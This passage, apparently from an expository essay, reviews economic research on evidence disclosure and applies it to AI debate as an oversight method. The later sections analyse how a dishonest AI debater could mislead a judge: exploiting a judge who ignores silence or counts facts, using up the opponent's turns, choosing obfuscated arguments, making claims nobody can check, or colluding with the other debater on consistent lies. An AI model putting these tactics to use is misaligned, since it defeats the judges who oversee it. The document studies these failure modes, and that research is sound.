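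After each round, all of these receivers saw the urn's color and every ball the sender could have shown. Farina and colleagues analysed only the last 15 rounds, yet their receivers stayed too optimistic, unlike those of Jin and colleagues, probably because the feedback was harder to learn from. A receiver who guesses 3 in the number game and then sees a 1 knows she made a mistake. But a receiver who says 64% after seeing an A will often find that the urn was red, and she can't tell from any single round that 50% would have been a better answer.

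Some senders were more honest than theory predicts. When the urn was red they showed their best balls, but when it was yellow they held back their best balls and often showed poor ones. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". They made up 9% of senders who could show three balls out of ten and 17% of those who could show three out of fifty. They averaged 32 points a round with ten balls and 51 with fifty, while senders who played close to the theory averaged 60 and 65.

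In the one-ball game, a deception-averse sender who has an A from a yellow urn may stay silent because the A would mislead, and a disclosure law would force him to show it. Farina and colleagues simulated such a law. The correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess stayed at 0.32 if receivers responded to each ball as before, and rose only to 0.34 if they interpreted every ball correctly. A law would do even less where evidence is plentiful, because senders could still choose the most flattering items.

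People also overlook missing evidence when nobody is trying to mislead them. In Benjamin Enke's 2020 experiments, *What You See Is All There Is*, participants estimated the average of a set of numbers after seeing only some of them, and they knew the rule that determined which ones were hidden. Many averaged only the numbers they saw. For many of these people, the missing numbers didn't come to mind, and the error became more common as the calculation grew more complex. Teaching such a receiver about senders' motives would help her little, because she must first remember that something is missing.

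### Vague statements and changing incentives

Besides staying silent or reporting exactly, a sender can make a statement that is true but vague. Li and Schipper let senders make statements such as "2 or 3" and changed the number of possible qualities between rounds. According to Jin and colleagues, behavior hardly differed between the versions, but players had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of qualities to another. A buyer who has learned to distrust a missing hygiene sticker may therefore have to learn again to distrust missing information on a food label. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) also studied vague disclosure, and Farina and Leccese list that experiment among those in which unraveling was incomplete.

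Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, varied what senders wanted. They represented each game as a graph, with an arrow from one type of sender to another if the first wants to pass for the second. In the number game every arrow points to a higher number, so the graph contains no loops, and the receiver can always find a worst case for a vague statement. If a sender with a 1 wants to pass for a 2 and a sender with a 2 wants to pass for a 1, the arrows form a loop, and the receiver has no worst case to assume when the sender says "1 or 2".

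Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found that receivers did worse and senders did better in games with loops. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's told her everything, while the others were vague. Receivers took account of the evidence they saw, and a model without equilibrium reasoning explained most of the behavior. Skepticism is therefore harder in games with loops, even for equally able players, because receivers cannot simply assume the worst.

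### Films, salad dressing and restaurant grades

Outside the laboratory, sellers often hide evidence. Film studios sometimes open a film "cold", without showing it to critics first. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios do this with weaker films and that American audiences don't fully allow for it, since these films earned more at the box office than similar films that critics had reviewed. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after American law required nutrition labels. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels but most of the fattier ones did not. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Many restaurants likewise did not post their hygiene grades until a law required it, and a study of business schools found that they mainly publicized the rankings in which they did well.

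It is tempting to treat each blank space as a sign of naive customers, but Dye's model produces the same pattern of silence with rational ones. The number game excluded rational reasons for hiding evidence, and real markets are full of them. Besides disclosure costs and sellers with nothing to show, Jin and colleagues list several less obvious reasons from earlier theory:

- A seller may decide not to test his product, so that nobody can later demand the results.
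- A firm may keep good news to itself because regular announcements would make any later silence look bad.
- A drug company that wants to avoid lawsuits may say nothing about its products' health risks, and this can discourage it from announcing good news too.
- A seller with an excellent reputation may leave modest certificates to rivals who need them.

Buyers' behavior is better evidence of naivety than sellers' silence, because naive and rational buyers should react differently when the hidden facts come out. Rational buyers may misjudge a particular silent product, but they judge silent products correctly on average. When a law then reveals everything, the worst of these products should lose customers and the better ones should gain them. If buyers are naive, silent products should lose customers as a group. The fall in sales of the fattiest dressings fits both accounts, so it doesn't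 prove that shoppers had been naive. A test would need to measure how the combined sales of all previously unlabeled dressings changed.

The film study comes closer to a proper test because it compares what audiences paid for cold-opened films as a group with what they paid for reviewed films of similar quality. But studios choose which films to open cold, and they may choose ones that would have sold well despite bad reviews, for reasons missing from the data.

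The English hygiene stickers are even harder to interpret, because the Food Standards Agency's figures cover only what owners do. To find out whether diners are naive, a researcher would have to ask them what rating they expect when a restaurant displays no sticker, or observe where they eat after they learn the rating.

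## Two opposed senders in place of a skeptical receiver

If a diner thinks too well of a restaurant that hasn't posted its rating, the owner of the café next door could correct her. He can look up the rating, and if it is a 1, he has a good reason to show her. Courts rely on the same idea when they hear opposing lawyers, and so does AI debate.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between senders brings out all the relevant evidence. A receiver who reasons well, knows what evidence to expect and knows what the sender wants may need only one sender, because the unraveling argument then applies. If she lacks that skill or knowledge, competition still brings out the evidence when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, but simply adding more senders may not be enough.

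### The proof and what it needs

Let x be the state and d*(x) the full-information decision, meaning the one the receiver would make if she saw all the evidence. Interests are sufficiently opposed if, for every state x and every other decision d that she might make, at least one sender prefers d*(x) to d. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, put the condition more simply: in each state, some sender wants that state to be known. The proof then takes four steps:

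1. Suppose that in state x the senders' messages lead the receiver to some decision d other than d*(x).
2. At least one sender prefers d*(x) to d.
3. That sender can report x exactly. The other messages are true, so none of them contradicts his report.
4. The receiver now knows x and chooses d*(x). The sender has gained by changing his message, so the original messages were not an equilibrium.

An equilibrium does exist, because if every sender reports x exactly, no single sender can hide it again.

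The proof requires no assumption about how the receiver interprets silence, and she doesn't have to know what evidence exists or what each sender wants. Grossman worried about house buyers who don't know which defects to ask about. A rival who wants to talk the price down will point out the defects without being asked.

But the sender who objects to the mistake can correct it only if he has the evidence, he can show it without loss to himself, and the receiver reads it correctly. He also needs a fair idea of what she will do if he keeps quiet. If he isn't sure, showing the evidence is the safe choice, because it guarantees him the decision she would make with full information.

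Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also work without opposed interests if the receiver is trying to promote the senders' welfare, as an arbitrator might. Suppose she wants to maximize the senders' total payoff. If a mistaken decision gives them a lower total than the right one would, at least one sender is worse off and will show the evidence.

### The number game with a rival

In the game with numbers from 1 to 5, a fully naive receiver guesses 3 when the seller is silent, so the seller shows a 4 or a 5 and hides a 1 or a 2. If he has a 3, the receiver guesses 3 whether he shows it or hides it, so we assume he hides it too.

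A rival also knows the number, and he loses £1 for every point of her guess. He shows a 1 or a 2 and would like to hide a 4 or a 5.

| Number | Guess with the seller alone | Guess with the rival alone | Guess with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The receiver's average squared error is 1 with either sender alone and 0 with both. Both senders are silent only when the value is 3, so her naive guess after silence is correct.

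Her guess would also be correct if she had chosen another number. If she always guessed 2 when both senders stayed silent, the seller would show every 3, 4 and 5 and the rival would show every 1, so only the 2s would stay hidden. If she guessed 2.5, one of them would always want to show the number, so she would never face silence. Her cursedness no longer matters, because the senders adjust to whatever she believes.

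### When the rival may have no evidence

Suppose the seller always knows the number but the rival lacks evidence with probability p. The 1s and 2s then stay hidden with probability p, and the naive receiver's average squared error is p. A rival who has evidence 90% of the time removes 90% of the harm from the receiver's naivety. Two such rivals remove 99% of it if they get their evidence independently, but a second rival who relies on the same source as the first removes no more.

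Whether the rival has evidence when the news is very bad matters more than how often he has it overall. Hidden 1s cause four-fifths of the receiver's error, because her guess of 3 is two points too high for them. If the rival can always prove a 2 but never a 1, her error falls only from 1 to 0.8. A seller who can hide evidence of his worst results from the rival therefore keeps most of his advantage.

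A rational receiver would not need the rival in this case, since she knows the seller always has the number and would guess 1 after silence. The rival matters to her when the seller might have nothing to show, as in Dye's model. In that situation, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that if two opposed senders may each hold the same piece of evidence, and the receiver can't tell whether either does, each discloses strictly less than he would alone.

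In the earlier example of Dye's model, a seller who has evidence half the time hides states below 0.414 on a scale from 0 to 1. Now suppose there is also a rival who wants a low guess and who independently has the evidence half the time. When both are silent, the seller is as likely to be hiding bad news as the rival is to be hiding good news, so the receiver guesses 1/2. The seller then hides everything below 1/2, because the receiver's guess after silence is higher than the 0.414 it was when he was alone.

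The rival still reduces the receiver's expected squared error, from 0.057 to 0.042, by showing her about half of the low states that the seller hides. A fully naive receiver gains more. She also guesses 1/2 after silence, and that guess is right on average when the two opposed senders are equally well informed, so her error falls from 0.0625 to the same 0.042. About half of the remaining error comes from states that one of the senders knew and hid.

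This depends on the two senders being equally likely to have evidence. If the seller has evidence nine times in ten and the rival one time in ten, a rational receiver guesses 0.25 after hearing nothing from either, and her error is 0.019. A naive receiver still guesses 1/2, and her error is 0.042, barely below the 0.046 she would have with the seller alone.

### When both senders prefer the same mistake

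Two sellers who want a high guess will both hide a 1. A second sender with the same interests can help if the first may lack evidence, but he won't correct a mistake that benefits them both.

Senders who disagree may still prefer the same mistaken guess to the truth. Suppose the naive receiver faces a seller who wants her guess to be as high as possible and a rival who wants it to be as close as possible to 3. If the number is 4 or 5, the seller wants to reveal it and the rival wants to hide it. But if it is 1 or 2, both prefer her mistaken guess of 3, so neither reveals the number and she does no better than with the seller alone. A rival whose ideal guess is 2.4 would reveal a 2 but hide a 1, because 3 is closer to his ideal than 1 is. Only a rival whose ideal guess is below 2 is sure to reveal both.

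Competitors in the same industry often have an interest in hiding the same facts. Two makers of similar painkillers may attack each other's prices and packaging while neither mentions a side effect that their products share. A third painkiller company would not help, but a patients' group or a company that sells a different kind of treatment might. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that when the senders' interests don't conflict enough, the receiver needs both competition and her own skepticism.

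### When the receiver counts evidence instead of weighing it

Opposed senders can make up for a receiver who misreads silence, but not for one who misreads the evidence in front of her.

Consider a product that would score 3 without any special features. It has four minor advantages, each worth a quarter of a point, and a serious fault that takes off three points, so its true score is 1. The receiver doesn't know these weights. She adds half a point for every good item she sees, takes off half a point for every bad one, and never gives a score above 5.

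If only the seller speaks, he shows the four advantages and the receiver guesses 5. If a rival then shows the fault, her guess falls to 4.5, which is still 3.5 points too high even though she has seen all the evidence. The rival wants to correct her but has nothing left to disclose. The fourth step of the proof fails because showing her the state no longer leads her to the full-information decision.

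He might find evidence about how much the fault should weigh, such as a mechanic's estimate of the repair cost. That works if she gives the estimate its proper weight instead of counting it as one more bad item. He could also split the fault into eight separate complaints. The seller can do the same with his advantages, and her guess then depends on who is better at splitting facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule out a related problem by assuming that the receiver can process every message without effort, so no sender can drown out the others with useless ones.

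### When each side can show only a few items

The proof also requires that the objecting sender can show all the evidence he needs. In the earlier example, a product had five customer scores between 0 and 1. The salesman could show only two, 0.9 and 0.8, and the buyer estimated the average at 0.58 whatever the other three were.

A rival who can also show two scores will choose the two lowest. If the hidden scores are all 0.7, he shows two of them. The buyer then knows that the last score lies between 0.7 and 0.8, and she estimates the overall average at 0.77, when the true average is 0.76. If the hidden scores are all 0, he shows two zeros, and she estimates the average at 0.42, when the true average is 0.34. Because her estimates now differ, she can tell the two products apart.

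The rival helps a naive buyer even more. A buyer who averages the scores she sees would estimate 0.85 from the salesman's scores alone. With the rival's scores as well, she estimates 0.775 for the better product and 0.425 for the worse one. These are almost the same as the estimates of a buyer who reasons correctly, because the downward bias in the rival's selection offsets the upward bias in the salesman's.

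In *Debates and Decisions* (2001), Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the best way to run a very short debate. Each of five facts is equally likely to favor either of two debaters, which gives 32 possible combinations. The debater favored by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener can hear only two arguments.

If one debater speaks alone and wins by showing any two facts in his favor, he wins wrongly in the ten combinations where he has exactly two. A better rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires him to show two from the same group. A debater with three facts on his side can always do so. A debater with only two can do so in four of the ten cases, so the listener errs in four of the 32 combinations.

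Letting the opponent reply cuts the number to three, although the listener still hears no more than two arguments. The first debater shows one fact, and his opponent must answer with a fact on his own side that the rule accepts as a reply:

| Fact shown | Accepted replies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the first debater shows fact 2 and his opponent has no accepted reply, the listener can conclude that facts 3 and 5 also favor the first debater, so he has three facts on his side and deserves to win. The rule still fails when the facts favoring the first debater are only 1 and 2, only 3 and 4, or only 1, 3 and 5. The listener also has to follow the rule strictly and ignore any reply it doesn't accept, even though that reply is a true fact in the opponent's favor.

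Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, consider debaters with much more evidence. A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually come with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case, and each wants a different answer. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, but the politician can check only four from each. Both economists can supply four, so he would learn nothing by counting them.

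He can still learn which economist had more examples to choose from by adding a requirement unrelated to wages. If he says he will favor examples from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some.

One of Heckett and Conitzer's methods is to announce a random ranking of everything the debaters might show and then favor whoever shows the higher-ranked item. If each economist offered a single example, the one with 32 would win 80% of the time. If the politician ranked sets of four examples instead, the wrong economist would win only about 0.2% of the time, because 35,960 sets can be made from 32 examples and only 70 from eight. But the politician would have to rank about 65 million sets if the examples could come from any of 200 historical periods, and each economist would have to search for his highest-ranked set.

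If each debater knows what evidence the other has, another method makes the error shrink even faster as the stronger side's advantage grows. The judge marks some of the possible arguments at random and favors those. Determining whether there is a rule that always picks the right winner is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

These rules require the judge to commit in advance and to know roughly how the amount of evidence relates to the truth. If the other eight examples were much more important, making the side with 32 wrong, the method would reliably pick the wrong winner.

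### When disclosure costs something

Adding an opposed sender can leave even a rational receiver worse off if senders must pay to disclose. In the main model of Kartik and colleagues, each sender may or may not get evidence, and what one sender gets is independent of what the other gets, given the state.

One of their examples can be restated as a dispute about whether a drug works. A doctor initially thinks the drug has a 50% chance of working. A company wants to raise that estimate and a critic wants to lower it, and each has an 80% chance of having evidence. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time. Otherwise it is a hint with a 70% chance of being correct. Disclosing evidence lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36, on a scale where moving the doctor from certainty that the drug fails to certainty that it works is worth 1.

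In the doctor's best equilibrium without a critic, the company discloses both proof and favorable hints. A hint raises her estimate to 0.7, which leaves the company with 0.34 after the cost. If the company stayed silent, her estimate would be only 0.307.

We now add the critic, assuming first that he discloses in the same way. A company with a favorable hint knows that the doctor's estimate after its silence will be too low. It also expects whatever she learns from the critic, including his silence, to move her closer to the truth on average. If it says nothing, it expects her final estimate to be 0.384, which is better than 0.34, so it saves its money. The critic reasons in the same way. In the only equilibrium, both disclose conclusive proof and keep their hints to themselves.

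The doctor's expected squared error is 0.1864 with the company alone and 0.19 with both senders. The loss is tiny, but it comes from adding a well-informed opponent, which many people would expect to help. At a slightly higher disclosure cost of 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which she does as well with both senders as with one.

If disclosure is free, adding a second sender to this model doesn't change what the first discloses, and the receiver gets more evidence. If hiding evidence is costly, a second sender makes the first disclose more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims about deaths and injuries. A company that hides bad news expects other people's evidence to move opinion against it anyway, so it has less reason to risk the fine.

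Lawyers' fees and the work of sorting documents make disclosure expensive in court, so Kartik and colleagues warn against assuming that opposing lawyers always bring out more evidence. They assume that the receiver interprets silence correctly and don't study naive receivers, who might gain more from a second sender.

### Sellers who can prove only their own quality

Unlike the two senders in the number game, each competing business usually has evidence about its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica show how this difference can make competition reduce disclosure, even when disclosure is free.

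In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients, independently of whether the other drug works. Half of all patients take whichever drug looks more promising. The other half take a drug only if they think it has more than a 50% chance of working for them. Each company decides in advance whether to let every patient learn if its drug would work for them. The table shows one company's share of all patients.

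| | Other company reveals nothing | Other company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| This company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| This company reveals | 20% | 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing and only 10% of them get a drug that works for them. If the companies colluded, both would reveal, because together they would then sell to 68% of patients instead of 50%. The share of patients who get a drug that works would rise to 36%.

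The result reverses if each company can also reveal whether its competitor's drug works. If both companies are silent, either one would raise its share from 25% to 40% by revealing this, and full revelation is then an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica derive from this a general condition under which competition never leads to strictly less information than collusion, whatever the senders want. Whatever the others reveal, each sender must be able to bring about alone any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When this condition fails, competition does worse for some preferences. The theorem covers senders who simultaneously choose what to reveal before they know the results. If they take turns, a sender may keep quiet because speaking would provoke the others into revealing something worse for him.

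Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, model firms that compete for naive consumers, who take too little notice when a firm stays silent about quality. They find that campaigns to educate consumers can encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive. Mandatory disclosure restores efficiency but shifts some of the gains from consumers to firms.

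### Experiments with competing sellers

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) added competition to the number game that Jin and colleagues had used. In April 2018, 173 people, mostly undergraduates, played 30 rounds without feedback at the University of Nottingham. In one version, each receiver faced a single sender. In the other, she faced two senders, each with his own number. She guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred. The computer then paid one of the two senders, with a 75% chance of choosing the one she preferred, and she earned more the closer her guess was to the paid sender's number.

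| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate for a 1 | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Reporting rate for a 2 | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| Reporting rate for a 3 | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Reporting rate for a 4 | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Reporting rate for a 5 | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| True average of unreported numbers | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Implied χ | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Competition made senders disclose more of the 2s, 3s and 4s. They had good reason to, because receivers nearly always preferred a sender who showed his number to one who didn't. A receiver could guess a visible number exactly and be sure of the highest payment.

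Competition didn't make receivers more skeptical. Their guesses after silence barely changed even though the hidden numbers were now lower, so they overestimated those numbers by more than before. Seeing one sender's number next to the other's blank made no significant difference to how suspicious they were of the blank, contrary to what Sheth had expected. Receivers still earned more under competition because they faced silence less often. Part of the gain came from being able to avoid silent senders, and without that advantage it was smaller and only marginally significant.

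Buyers gained much less in an experiment with more complicated evidence. *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams* (Zhang 2018) reports sessions run with Stefan Penczynski at the University of Mannheim. Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 points and ten noisy measurements of its value, any of which the seller could show. Buyers did best by bidding what they thought the product was worth. Each buyer faced a single seller in one version and chose among four in the other.

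| | One seller | Four competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Average excess of shown measurements over true value | 75 | 46 |
| Amount by which buyers marked them down | 67 | 14 |
| Average overbid | 6 | 25 |
| Buyer's average payoff | 40.5 | 42.7 |

Buyers who faced one seller corrected for nearly all of his selection of evidence. With four sellers, buyers had more evidence and less exaggeration to correct, but they corrected so little of it that they overbid by about four times as much. Their earnings hardly changed. The difference in overbidding persisted in the later rounds.

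Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025), in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found the same pattern and traced it to how the experimenters described the situation. Calling it competitive rather than monopolistic was enough to make buyers less skeptical. Penczynski and colleagues compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts.

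Neither experiment tests Milgrom and Roberts's result for opposed interests. A seller could show evidence only about his own product, so no one had both the evidence and the motive to expose what another seller was hiding. Zhang points out that this restriction is closer to ordinary markets, where companies don't often reveal information about competitors' products. Buyers in such markets seem to become less skeptical, as if a rival would warn them, and Penczynski and colleagues note that firms could exploit this by making a market look more competitive than it is.

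## What the disclosure results imply for the honesty argument in AI debate

In AI debate, each system can win only if the other loses, so a rival has good reason to warn the judge. Irving and colleagues base their case for the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose to a capable opponent, and training will teach both debaters to argue honestly. The result is an *honest equilibrium*, in which neither debater can gain by switching to dishonest argument. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as empirical and think it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

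In one example, Alice says there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge has no time to count them. The rules require Alice to give a separate count for each half of the range, and she says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. The count for the upper half is one too high, and Bob points this out. Alice then has to split the upper half in the same way. After about ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. If Alice had started with 168, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

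Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who makes only quick checks can use perfectly played debates to settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that a computer could solve with limited memory but perhaps over a very long time. They present this as an analogy, since the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and replaces the human judge with an algorithm.

### How the two arguments match

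*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, includes the open problem of how debate works when the AI systems choose strategically what to reveal, and under what assumptions it then fails. The agenda suggests looking for ideas in several branches of economics, including Milgrom's 1981 work on disclosure.

Milgrom and Roberts's proof gives part of an answer. In it, a sender who would lose from a mistaken decision shows the evidence, and the receiver then decides correctly. Each premise of the proof has a counterpart in debate.

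| Disclosure with opposed senders | AI debate | How debate can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Some sender prefers the right decision to the mistaken one | A mistaken verdict costs one debater the win | Both debaters have committed to wrong answers |
| That sender can show the evidence | The honest debater can find a refutation and present it | The flaw is too hard to find, or there is too little room to explain it |
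| Senders can't fake evidence | The judge can check the facts in dispute | Debaters make claims that nobody can check |
| The receiver reads the evidence correctly | The judge gives the refutation its proper weight | The judge is biased or can't follow the argument |

Although debaters have opposite interests in who wins, sometimes neither has an interest in telling the truth. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. If Hawaii would be better than either, neither gains by saying so once the debate is under way, because a debater who switches answers loses. The incentive to give the best answer has to come before the debate starts, when a debater who expects to face Bali does best to choose Hawaii. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but decided against it because the two could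 then agree on a consistent set of lies.

The honest debater also has to be about as strong as the dishonest one, since a much stronger liar may make claims the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues would use two copies of the same system, and they suggest letting each copy see the other's internal computations. They are less sure about the judge, because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and nobody knows whether human judges are good enough for honesty to win.

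### Ignoring silence and misreading evidence

Together, these premises suggest that debate, like disclosure games with opposed senders, can work more easily with a judge who fails to account for silence than with one who misreads what the debaters show her. This is an inference from the disclosure theorems, and neither Milgrom and Roberts nor Irving and colleagues prove it for AI debate.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) offers a simplified model, called *feature debate*, for testing the idea. The world is a list of facts that the debaters know and the judge doesn't. The question has an answer between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a restaurant is safe. Each debater states an answer, and then they take turns revealing facts until each has revealed N of them. They can't lie about a fact. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's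 answer and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between the debater's own answer and that estimate. If Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.6, Alice earns 0.1 and Bob loses 0.1.

The judge in this model draws the right conclusion from each fact she sees, but she never asks why a debater revealed that fact and not another. She is therefore as naive about silence as a fully cursed receiver. Even so, Kovařík and Carey prove that the truth wins whenever the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater alone can reveal all of them.

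Suppose the judge starts with even odds that a restaurant is safe. Alice has three facts that favor safety, such as a recent deep clean, and each is twice as likely in a safe restaurant as in an unsafe one. Bob has one fact, an outbreak of food poisoning, but it is 16 times as likely in an unsafe restaurant as in a safe one. If the facts are independent evidence, the odds that the restaurant is safe are 8 to 16, a probability of 33%.

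The table compares the judge in Kovařík and Carey's model with one who counts facts instead of weighing them. The counting judge doubles the odds of safety for each fact in favor and halves them for each fact against.

| Facts each debater can reveal | Judge who ignores silence but weighs facts correctly | Judge who counts facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 80% |

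The judge who ignores silence is too pessimistic at first, because Bob's one strong fact comes out before all of Alice's weak ones. Her estimate improves as the debate gets longer and ends at the correct answer. But the counting judge moves further from the truth as she sees more, and Bob, who would like to correct her, has nothing left to reveal. Training would make this worse, because debaters get more reward for giving the answer the judge will end up believing, so with three turns each, both would learn to say 80%.

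Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits also supports the inference, since its judge did not account for how debaters choose pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose three pixels each, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

The liar in these debates had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could instead win by getting the judge to pick any wrong digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In many of its wins, the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To prove that a 5 was not an 8, the honest debater needed to reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have had ink, but the rules didn't allow this even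 though the debater knew where such pixels were.

### When the transcript is short

Ignoring what debaters leave out does more harm when they can reveal only a few facts. Suppose a kitchen passes inspection only if four items are all clean, and each is as likely to be clean as dirty. In fact, all four are clean. Alice can prove this by revealing every item. Bob has no dirty item to show, so he reveals irrelevant facts, such as the color of the walls.

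| Facts each debater can reveal | Estimate of a judge who ignores silence | Estimate of a judge who considers Bob's silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

A judge who takes Bob's silence into account needs only one turn from each side, because Bob would have shown any dirty item. A judge who ignores silence needs Alice to prove every item clean. If she has too few turns to do that, both debaters do best by giving an answer that is much too low.

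Debate is appealing largely because it can be short, but that requires the judge to accept claims that the opponent leaves unchallenged. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal treated a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of it. The game with one pixel per debater depends on the same inference. So debate doesn't need skeptical inference when there is room to show everything that matters, but in a short debate the judge has to draw the right conclusion from a debater's silence.

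Kovařík and Carey describe other questions that debates answer badly when they end too early. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of items are dirty, and each item is as likely to be dirty as clean. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until she has seen every item, so if each debater has one turn too few, both answer 50% and are always off by 50 percentage points. If dirty items are rare, her estimate swings with each dirty item she sees. Suppose there are ten items, each with a 1% chance of being dirty, and all ten are dirty. Her estimate of the chance that the number is odd starts at 9%, rises to 92% after she sees one dirty item, and falls to 7% after she sees a second.

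In such a debate, whoever speaks last has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speakers changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

A dishonest debater can also waste the other debater's turns. Bob might reveal that the fridge failed a temperature check, and Alice would then have to use a turn to reveal that the thermometer was broken. If she needs three facts to explain away one of his, he can use up all her turns with true statements.

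Short debates work better when a few facts matter much more than the rest. In one version of the model, each fact can affect the answer half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a fact. If each debater takes N turns, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how far the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. If L is 1 and each debater takes sixteen turns, the error is at most 1/16.

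The judge can also limit her error if the facts are independent and each debater reveals his strongest ones first. No hidden fact on a debater's side can then be stronger than the last one he showed. The skeptical buyer draws the same conclusion in Milgrom's game with limited room. If the judge knows how many facts there are, she can work out how far the hidden ones could move her estimate.

### Claims that the judge cannot check

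Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of feature debate because an opponent could point out a false statement and the judge could test it. That reasoning covers only statements that somebody can test. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their original proposal, the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie, but this doesn't deter a lie that no one can expose.

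In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) model the extreme case, in which debate is cheap talk. Debaters can send any message regardless of the truth, and they care only about the verdict. Such a game always has a babbling equilibrium, so in the worst case a debate leaves the judge no better informed than she was without it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found informative debates, and their result shows only that competition alone doesn't guarantee one.

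Verifiable evidence removes this worst case, because a debater who can prove the right answer will do so rather than babble. Real debates are only partly verifiable. If the debaters quote a document, a program can check that the words are there, but their account of what the passage means may still be cheap talk.

Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative form of debate that includes a check on quotations, and prove that it does at least as well as competition in the worst case. But the proof assumes that debaters want to inform the judge, and competition was meant to make debaters do so even when they only want to win.

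### Refutations that the honest debater cannot find

In the dispute about prime numbers, Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. The general theory assumes he can do much more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that it lets an honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real computer could do for a long problem. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a practical amount of computation. In these debates, however, the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge, so they can no longer narrow the debate to one small part of it.

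Beth Barnes described a harder form of the problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Suppose a quick mathematical test shows that a huge number isn't prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on a factoring problem that may be beyond any computer.

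This puts the honest debater in the position of Dye's uninformed manager, who stays silent because he has nothing to show, so the judge can't treat his silence as a concession. Suppose half of all arguments contain a flaw, and the honest debater finds it 90% of the time. An argument he doesn't refute then has a 91% chance of being sound. If he finds only half the flaws, the chance falls to 67%, and if he finds none, his silence carries no information. Dishonest debaters have an incentive to choose arguments with flaws that are hard to find, so training could make this inference less useful over time.

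Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a reply in which the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. As Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it, a round goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
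3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or correct.
4. The claim she picked becomes the subject of the next round. In the last round, the judge decides directly whether the claim is true.

In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's estimates for the smaller claims fit his earlier estimate for the larger one. Alice gains if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses if they are not. The stakes more than double every round, so a correct prediction late in the debate outweighs all earlier losses.

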